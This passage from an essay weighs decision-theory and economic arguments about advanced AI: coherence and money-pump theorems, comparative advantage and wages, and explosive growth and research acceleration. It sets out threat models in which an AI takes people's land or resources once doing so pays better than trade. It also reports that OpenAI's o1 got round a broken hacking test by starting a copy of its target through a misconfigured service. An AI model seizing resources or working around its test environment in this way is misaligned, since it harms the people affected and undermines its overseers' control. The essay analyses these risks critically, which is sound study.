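Thornley's rule also defeats this scheme. An agent that has refused the album won't take the album minus $1, and one that has refused the egg minus $1 won't take the egg minus $2. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg minus $1, so the agent has no reason to pay.

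Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you should stick to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this rule would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. He argues that once the album is no longer on offer, the fact that you could have had it is a sunk cost and shouldn't stop you from taking the album minus a dollar.

This may be right about rationality, but the AI argument is a prediction about what machines will do. Thornley needs to show only that a capable system could follow the rule and would have some reason to. A developer could program the rule in, or training that penalised pointless losses might produce it, as long as the system could remember which options it had turned down. A critic objected in a later discussion that real agents don't know which trades are coming and so would still risk losses. Thornley replied that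 an agent with complete preferences can also miss a better deal it didn't foresee.

### Where the specialists agree

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley's essay with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any state of the world to any other. If nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it began, its preferences contain no circles like the academic's. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent whose preferences contain no circles may still not maximise expected utility. Shah had also noted that his set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

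By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematics. An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had. No theorem reaches that conclusion without assuming completeness. Shah still thought the usual summaries were reasonable, since nobody can list every assumption of a theorem in plain English. Thornley answered that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Thornley is right that leaving them out matters, because a reader of the usual summaries would think mathematics had settled a question about AI that it leaves open.

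The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump for continuity either. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether 10% or one in a trillion. It violates continuity and its choices look strange, but it gets a little safety for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Gustafsson says much the same, and calls his own argument for continuity only "almost" a money pump.

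They differ on completeness. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires it, and Thornley doubts that capable AI systems will satisfy it. Bales suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour, though he doesn't defend this at length. Even the most committed defender of money pumps among them doesn't claim to have money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

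### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah had raised a separate objection in 2018. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the main idea: whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case it got everything it wanted for three pence, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. A simpler way to construct such a utility function is to assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

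A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility for a utility function that rewards twitching. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical reply to Shah, grants that the argument is "technically sound" but says Shah overlooks a connection between coherence and goals.

Shah and Thornley use different ideas of an outcome, so Shah's view that any behaviour fits the formula is compatible with Thornley's view that some agents don't fit it. If an outcome is just what the agent ends up owning, the formula rules some agents out, but the example of the egg's owner shows that an agent can violate it without losing anything, so the first step of the AI argument fails. If an outcome includes the time and order of every trade, all agents fit the formula and it predicts nothing, so the fourth step fails.

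Gustafsson limits the second problem by arguing that some preferences are irrational, such as caring, for its own sake, about whether you have fallen for a money pump. But an AI system could have such preferences even if they are irrational.

The words "without limit" in the fourth step also need separate support. A machine whose goal is to have exactly one cup of coffee can maximise expected utility. Bales contrasts this modest goal with a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, at any time and place. A system with that goal could always benefit from more computers. The theorem does not make either goal more likely than the other.

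### Is it worth avoiding every loss?

The argument's second step, that a capable AI system won't leave itself open to sure losses, is also weaker than it looks. Bales observes that company boards survive in ruthless markets even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing between plans X, Y and Z:

| Director | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Alice | Z, X, Y |
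| Bob | X, Y, Z |
| Carol | Y, Z, X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. In principle, a swindler could exploit this by charging the board a fee for each swap until it is back where it started. In practice, swindlers have easier methods, such as lying, which work just as well on a board with consistent preferences.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Computing expected utilities exactly is intractable for an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world. Developers could put the effort of making a system consistent into making it better at spotting fraud instead. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring consistency either, since people violate the axioms while many animals roughly satisfy them. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

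He does think that development will push AI systems towards approximating maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021) also argues that there is such a pressure in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where "goal-directed" means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This claim is more plausible than the original, but the pressure can be weak, and other pressures can oppose it.

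### Goal-directed AI without a theorem

Some defenders of the original argument reply to Shah that if developers reward a system for the results it achieves, training will remove any tendency to run in circles for its own sake. This is probably true, but it is a claim about how developers train AI systems, and it doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Commercial pressure also favours goal-directed AI. A company that uses an AI agent to book flights wants it to try another website when the first one crashes. As companies hand over longer tasks, they will place more value on systems that keep working towards a result despite obstacles. Shah himself thinks there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed which don't depend on coherence. The prediction that developers will build goal-directed AI therefore passes the removal test.

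The prediction that every sufficiently capable system will pursue one fixed goal without limit does not survive expert review. The company booking flights also wants its agent to stop when told to, and does not need one that can rank every possible future. Training might still produce a system with such a goal, but experiments on trained models are better evidence about whether it does than the axioms of expected utility are.

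Refuting the theorem doesn't make AI safe. A system might have no preference between two ways of seizing power and still prefer both to obeying people. But incomplete preferences might help with safety, and Thornley has proposed training agents to have them so that they let people shut them down. Unlike Russell's robot, a robot with a preferential gap between delivering the coffee and being switched off needn't disable the person with the off switch. A slightly better chance of delivering the coffee wouldn't sway it, just as an extra dollar doesn't sway someone choosing between the egg and the album.

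Decision theory cannot establish whether training will reliably produce such a gap in a very capable system. Thornley thinks safety researchers had neglected the idea because they believed that agents with incomplete preferences were bound to be exploitable. If so, the borrowed claim both overstated the danger and steered researchers away from a possible way to reduce it.

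## Economics: would AI find it worth trading with humans?

Economics also supplies one of the most popular reasons not to worry. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine and they swap one unit of each, they end up with the same goods, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

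People unworried about AI apply this to a machine that does every job better than a human. They argue that the machine, or the company that owns it, would still gain by trading with people, so people will keep their jobs. In a bolder version of the argument, a superintelligence would keep people alive because they are useful trading partners.

### Designs and meals

Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either designs or meals.

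| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The AI cooks 25 times as fast, but it gives up a whole design for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only a quarter of one. Because the human gives up less to cook a meal, the human has a comparative advantage in cooking.

Both sides gain if each meal trades for between a quarter of a design and one design. At half a design per meal, the human cooks four meals in an hour and trades them for two designs, twice as many as the human could have made in that time. The AI gives up two designs for the meals, whereas cooking them itself would have meant making four fewer designs. If the AI wants four meals, together they produce those meals and 97 designs in an hour without trade, and the same meals and 100 designs with it.

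Making the AI ten times faster at both tasks doesn't change this, because it still gives up one design for each meal it cooks. But the trade matters very little to the AI. Even if it gives the human the least they would accept, an hour of human cooking saves it only the 108 seconds it needs to make three designs. For the faster AI, the saving is about 11 seconds.

The example also relies on four assumptions.

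| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The AI's working time is scarce. | It can cook without giving up any designs, so it has no use for a cook. |
| Neither side can take the other's resources. | The stronger side may do better by taking them than by trading. |
| Nothing cheaper can replace either side. | The AI buys its meals from a kitchen robot. |
| Trading costs little. | Two minutes spent instructing the human wipe out the gain. |

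### A wage that doesn't cover the rent

Now suppose the human needs a plot of land to live on and rents one for 5 designs a day. Ten hours of cooking, at half a design per meal, earns 20 designs and leaves 15 after rent. Then the AI's owner realises that solar panels and computers on the same plot would give the AI an extra hour of working time each day, enough for 100 designs, and offers the landlord 90 a day. The human can't match that, because even at one design per meal, the most the AI would ever pay, ten hours of cooking earns only 40.

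When the plot changes hands, the economy gains 100 designs a day and loses 40 meals, which the AI could replace by giving up 40 designs. Total output rises by the equivalent of 60 designs, but the human has nowhere to live. Ricardo's law still holds, since cooking remains the human's best-paid work, but the law doesn't imply that this work pays enough to live on. A human who owned the plot could stay. Someone with two plots could live on one and rent out the other for 90 designs a day, more than twice what cooking could earn.

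Matthew Barnett, one of the critics of the evolution analogy, makes the general argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aY/L. AI that can do any job adds to labour, and investment adds to capital, but nobody can make more land. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold, output grows about 500-fold and the wage falls by half, unless better technology makes up the difference.

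Barnett thinks technology may well make up the difference for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output by 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits can't justify the 20-year figure, which depends on whether AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and railways they use.

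Before the Industrial Revolution, workers starved when wages fell below subsistence, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. If an AI costs less to run than a person costs to feed, wages can fall below subsistence and stay there.

Horses are the usual counterexample, and a good one, to the idea that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage guarantees anyone a living. Charles Dillon notes in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* that since 1890 their number has fallen by 40% worldwide and by 90% in Europe. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that work didn't cover their upkeep. Their decline is much weaker evidence about what will happen to people, who can own land, vote and learn new trades.

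### The argument from scarce computing power

The economist Noah Smith gives the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that it needs computing power and people don't. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, but the same computing power would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much value.

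Many readers replied that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for it, so the value given up by using an AI as a doctor will keep rising. Ricardo's law doesn't imply that this value will rise. The first AI systems take the most valuable engineering work, and later ones do less valuable work. If the next-best use of the computing power were worth only $50, an AI could do the human doctor's $200 worth of work for $10, and the doctor couldn't charge more than $10 for it.

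*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, the price of computing settles at a constant level instead of rising forever, and no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that would do the same work. The human cook could therefore earn no more for an hour's work than the cost of 144 seconds of the AI's time.

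People can cook only so many meals, so as AI systems multiply, the AIs start cooking too. The price of a meal then settles at one design, which is what an AI gives up to cook it. The human earns the best possible wage, four designs an hour, but the AI no longer gains anything from the trade. People can therefore earn high wages even when AI doesn't need them.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a few workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked as people used to. If they produced more there than they added to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But an efficient market already maximizes output, so they must add at least as much in the AI economy, and the market pays them for it.

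This is the strongest result on the optimistic side, but it concerns workers as a group. When better algorithms suddenly make a job automatable and computing is plentiful, the wages of people with that skill can drop at once. Wages also stop keeping up with the economy. Eight billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each total about 10^25 FLOP/s, and Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of computers.

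The proof also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the no-AGI zone would have to compete for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and shows that wages and rents combined would still rise, though tenants could be worse off. Anton Korinek, another economist, is more pessimistic about wages in *The economics of transformative AI*. He expects them to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse, and says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs.

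A 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib compares workers to a weaver's apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind bobbins faster, but winding took time away from the loom. The essay acknowledges that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the parties share the gains. It argues that computing will stay scarce, partly because engineers can make transistors only about 140 times denser. But the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, far more than shrinking transistors could explain in two years, so costs could keep falling after transistors stop shrinking.

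Econlib's essay also predicts that people will move into work that needs judgement and human contact. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that similar arguments assume most workers have the kind of strategic knowledge that complements AI.

Smith says his argument shows only that good jobs are possible. Computing power is a limit specific to AI, but AI and people both need energy and land, and the owners of AI might outbid other people for them. He thinks horses lost out this way. Their feed was getting cheaper, but they took up city land and people's time, which cars made more profitable to use in other ways. He hopes people will do better because chip factories are so expensive and hard to build that energy may not be what limits AI, and because most governments would step in before their citizens starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said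 readers could see it as advocating legal limits on data centres.

His optimism therefore depends on governments continuing to protect people whose work matters less and less. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores how that could fail. Elites have always needed other people as workers and soldiers. If robots filled both roles, Carvalho argues, elites would have less reason to keep public education or democracy, and they might gain by replacing people even in work where people have a comparative advantage. He compares the possible result to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and Smith also thinks AI owners with robot armies are unlikely to take over, but neither judgment follows from trade theory.

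### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that could surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily spare but wouldn't send to a stranger who asked.

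Yudkowsky compares offering to trade with a superintelligence to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from it, he can buy one for less elsewhere. Humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He adds that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". Europeans who arrived in the Americas could trade with the people living there, but they didn't necessarily value those people's labour more than the land.

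A later post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, accepts that trade won't protect people from a superintelligence but gives a more precise reason. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency. Under his law, both sides gain only if each can choose to be left alone, and horses never had that choice. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted the Portuguese to make wine, because that is efficient, but need not have given them any cloth in return. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but could gain more by also taking their land.

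The post is right to separate the two problems. A tenant who can't pay the rent loses out even in a lawful market where everyone is free to refuse a trade, whereas an owner forced off their land loses out because they don't have that freedom. Yudkowsky's example of the horses combines both problems, which makes it harder to see which assumption has failed.

The cook's plot shows that trade by itself is a weak protection. Suppose the human owns the plot and won't leave. Trade saves the AI at most 30 designs a day, while taking the plot would bring it 100. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 30%. For an AI ten times as productive, trade is still worth at most 30 designs a day but the plot is worth 1,000, so any chance above 3% is enough. Severe penalties for failure would raise these thresholds, but the added protection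 would come from the penalties rather than from trade.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people if guarantees already protect them, but otherwise adds no security. Countries differ from the cook because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild.

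Smith and Yudkowsky disagree less about economics than it seems. Smith writes about AI systems that people own, under governments that enforce property rights, and he lists AI gaining ownership of itself as a separate worry. Yudkowsky writes about a superintelligence that no government can restrain. In the comments on Dillon's essay, one participant said that comparative advantage doesn't meaningfully apply to superintelligence, which is right if the AI can take what it wants. Another replied that comparative advantage always applies but doesn't matter, because wages can fall to zero anyway. That reply is right about an AI that has to pay for what it wants.

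### Jobs and survival without Ricardo

The forecast that people will keep well-paid jobs partly survives without Ricardo's law. The law supports the claim that some work will be worth giving to people, but not that the work will pay well. Pay depends on how scarce computing power remains, whether customers will pay extra for a human athlete or companion, and what governments do. These factors could keep wages high for a long time, but none guarantees it.

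In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that living standards could rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people have other sources of income, such as investments. Their company works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this being true. Their argument is plausible for people who own shares or land, but others would need a government or someone else to give them part of the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource.

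The claim that a superintelligence would keep people alive in order to trade with them fails the test because it depends entirely on Ricardo's law. Even with the law, the claim follows only if people can already stop the superintelligence from taking what they have. A superintelligence that cared about people could keep them alive with little energy. Yudkowsky puts the energy needs of everyone's bodies at 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But then people would survive because the superintelligence cared about them, and trade would be unnecessary.

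Yudkowsky can make his reply without the examples of horses and Arnault, because an agent that wants more resources, doesn't care about people and can safely take what they have will take it. To forecast extinction, he also has to show that AI systems will be like this. He argues that companies would regard an AI content with one solar panel in the woods as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model found its target computer broken, used a misconfigured service to start a new copy of it and got the answer from the copy. The test is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but a model can persist at a task without seeking all the resources it can get.

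## Economics: could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

Restrepo and Barnett disagree about wages, but both expect AI to make the economy much larger. People also disagree about how quickly it could do so. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it about every 23 years. Some people think advanced AI could raise growth to 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth. At 30%, the economy would double about every 2.6 years.

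*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI could make the economy grow ten times faster by 2100. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had defined transformative AI in a draft as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. If economics could rule out such growth, it would also rule out transformative AI in that sense. Davidson concluded that economics can't rule it out. He gave a probability of at least 10% to explosive growth this century, and at least 25% to growth slowing so much that by 2100 the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

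### More people, more ideas

Income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But the growth of total world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years, taking thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to these data, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. Output can't become infinite, but many other simple curves that fit the data reach 30% growth a year within a few decades.

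Davidson first argues that a feedback loop caused this acceleration. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. The loop could start again if AI systems could replace people in both production and research, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

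His second argument uses models that economists built to explain the steady growth since 1900. In these models, a shortage of workers limits what new machines can add. A bakery with ten bakers gains little from its fiftieth oven. But if machines can also do the bakers' work, each new machine can add as much as the last. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, their owners reinvest half of it, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines grows by 15% a year, and output grows with it. If better technology raises the $40 to $80, growth rises to 35%. Davidson found that a wide range of standard models give explosive growth once machines can replace labour very effectively.

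The third argument is that growth has sped up before, for reasons economists don't fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another speedup.

The early data behind the first argument are poor. A reader of Davidson's announcement had written a master's thesis testing the economist Michael Kremer's influential version of the feedback theory against population estimates from radiocarbon dating. The link between population and growth did not seem to hold. Population rose in a few jumps separated by long stagnation, and China's seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. The thesis is weak evidence because, as the reader warned, parts of it were rushed. But a few unexplained jumps would support the feedback theory much less than a smooth acceleration would. The second argument is safer because it doesn't depend on ancient history.

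### An economist's objections

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report. Benjamin Jones praised its balance in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* but thought 30% growth was very unlikely.

Jones objected to the idea that one tenfold rise in the growth rate makes another plausible. If growth was once 0.3%, it has risen tenfold to 3%, and a second tenfold rise gives 30%. But if it was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning gives 300%. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

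Davidson broadly agreed with this criticism and said he would rely on the ratio less. He still found it useful against people who dismiss 30% growth as absurd, since an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted long enough for the economy to double several times. This excludes zero growth, but by his own figures growth stayed near 0.03% for thousands of years, so the ratio could still be either 10 or 100. The historical record is a reason to keep an open mind about 30% growth, but not to expect it.

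Jones also argued that 30% growth a year would make people roughly 1,000 times richer in 25 years (more exactly, 1.3^25 is about 700). Average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so by his comparison those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of making each person richer, and Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison.

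Davidson then suggested an easier route to enormous growth. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, and some people spend over $1 million. If AI let everyone live as those people do, incomes would rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth, and he thought this wouldn't need much new infrastructure. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that he had seen no account of how AI would fix these. Davidson pointed out that skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there, which suggests that a shortage of skill is part of the problem. He may be right about that, but people who spend $1 million a year also buy beachfront land and other people's time, which AI can't multiply so easily.

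Jones also worried about political resistance. Airlines and pilots would try to block whatever made aeroplanes worthless, and public-sector unions would resist replacing government workers. Davidson thought this could cause long delays but not permanent ones, because one region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the rest, and others would probably copy it.

Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement by the end. Jones said that a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, was more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply incomes by 250 billion. Davidson agreed that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

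A second reviewer was more receptive and found explosive growth conceivable for a few decades, but questioned what people would do with the output. Bill Gates's wealth had recently grown by about $4 billion in a year, which the reviewer took as a rough ceiling on what anyone could consume. Average income would reach that ceiling in 46 years at 30% growth, compared with at least 600 years at 2%. Once it did, growth might stop because people had nothing left to want. The reviewer also asked why anyone should expect humans to stay in charge of an economy whose new ideas came from AI.

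### How one slow task holds back the rest

Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. As some things become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on what is still expensive, such as medical care and travel, and slow progress there holds back growth in the whole economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent as better technology made food cheap. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

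A model with two tasks shows how strong the effect can be. Let a be the output of one task and b the output of the other, both starting at 1. If the tasks are equally important and neither can easily replace the other, total output might be their harmonic mean:

total = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If AI automates the first task while people keep producing 1 unit of the second, the total can't rise above 2, however large a becomes. There is no such limit if AI automates both tasks, or if the tasks are perfect substitutes, so that the total is the ordinary average of a and b.

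| Output of the automated task | Total, if tasks are hard to substitute | Total, if they are perfect substitutes | Total, if AI automates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the second column, the automated task's share of spending falls from 50% to 9% when its output rises tenfold, much as farming's share did.

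Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income would rise by only 50%. In a similar calculation, Davidson used what he understood to be a standard figure for how easily tasks substitute for one another, and found that income would quadruple. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach Jones's level of income in about 18 months and Davidson's in about five years. On either estimate, automating half the economy would produce a short period of rapid growth rather than decades of it.

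How much output can grow therefore depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI automates. If output is the harmonic mean of many equally important tasks, it can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by the share that AI can't do. Automating 90% of tasks allows output to rise tenfold, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold rise. To sustain 30% growth for 25 years, AI would have to automate about 99.86% of tasks, or about 96% on Davidson's more generous assumption.

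These calculations leave out two points that support Davidson's argument. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can move to the remaining tasks. If that doubled b in the two-task model, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. AI could also invent new things that people want, and Davidson asks how much they would pay to live for more than 1,000 years.

On the other side, Jones doubts that automating a task always lets us do more of it. A million extra self-driving cars won't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Faster trips require someone to invent a better way to travel, and inventing requires experiments. An AI scientist that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait years for people or machines to build one.

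### The 2026 forecasts

In 2021 Davidson found a survey of long-run growth in which every expert was at least 90% sure that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But the experts received data only from 1900 onwards and no information about how advanced AI might affect growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) filled this gap with *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

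Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

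Each group then forecast the growth of the American economy, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress is rapid. The medians were:

| Group | 2025–29, main forecast | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, main forecast | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
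| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All of these figures are far below 30%. Even with rapid progress, the typical economist put only a 10% chance on growth above 7% in the late 2040s. The typical AI expert's equivalent figure was 9.3%.

Economists still expected rapid AI progress to make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%, and AI would account for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. The richest 10% of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Unemployment would be only 6%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

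The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take a long time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

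Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario than about which scenario was likely. The first kind of disagreement accounted for 16% of the spread in their forecasts for 2025–29, and the second for only 0.3%. The remaining 84% or so came from each economist's own uncertainty. These results are evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about how quickly AI will improve, not about economics. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

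Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this result. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining very different robots, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. This effect would have to be very large to reverse the finding, though, since 16% is about 50 times 0.3%.

The study is good evidence that economists don't expect explosive growth, but it doesn't test Davidson's central claim. His models give explosive growth when AI can replace nearly all labour, whereas in the study's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks. That gap matters because in the harmonic-mean model, automating 90% of tasks gives a tenfold rise, while automating 99.9% gives a thousandfold rise. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. The slow scenario already looks too slow for software,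 where AI systems now often finish day-long tasks.

Economists' published estimates are much further apart than the survey's medians. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Part of the gap between these two estimates exists because Acemoglu is writing about much weaker AI.

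### Bottlenecks in AI research

Davidson's feedback loop should appear first in AI research, because most of the work happens on computers and the product is better AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, measures how much the company's agents help its researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

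Uneven success creates bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and agents can do eight days' work instantly but none of the rest. The project now takes two days, and making the agents better at the work they already do won't shorten it further. OpenAI had predicted something like this in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. It expected the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time, and computing power to become a more important limit. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

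The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

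Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons in three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
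2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two are equally important, progress in algorithms is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required factor to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress, which is a clear example of the bottlenecks Jones describes.

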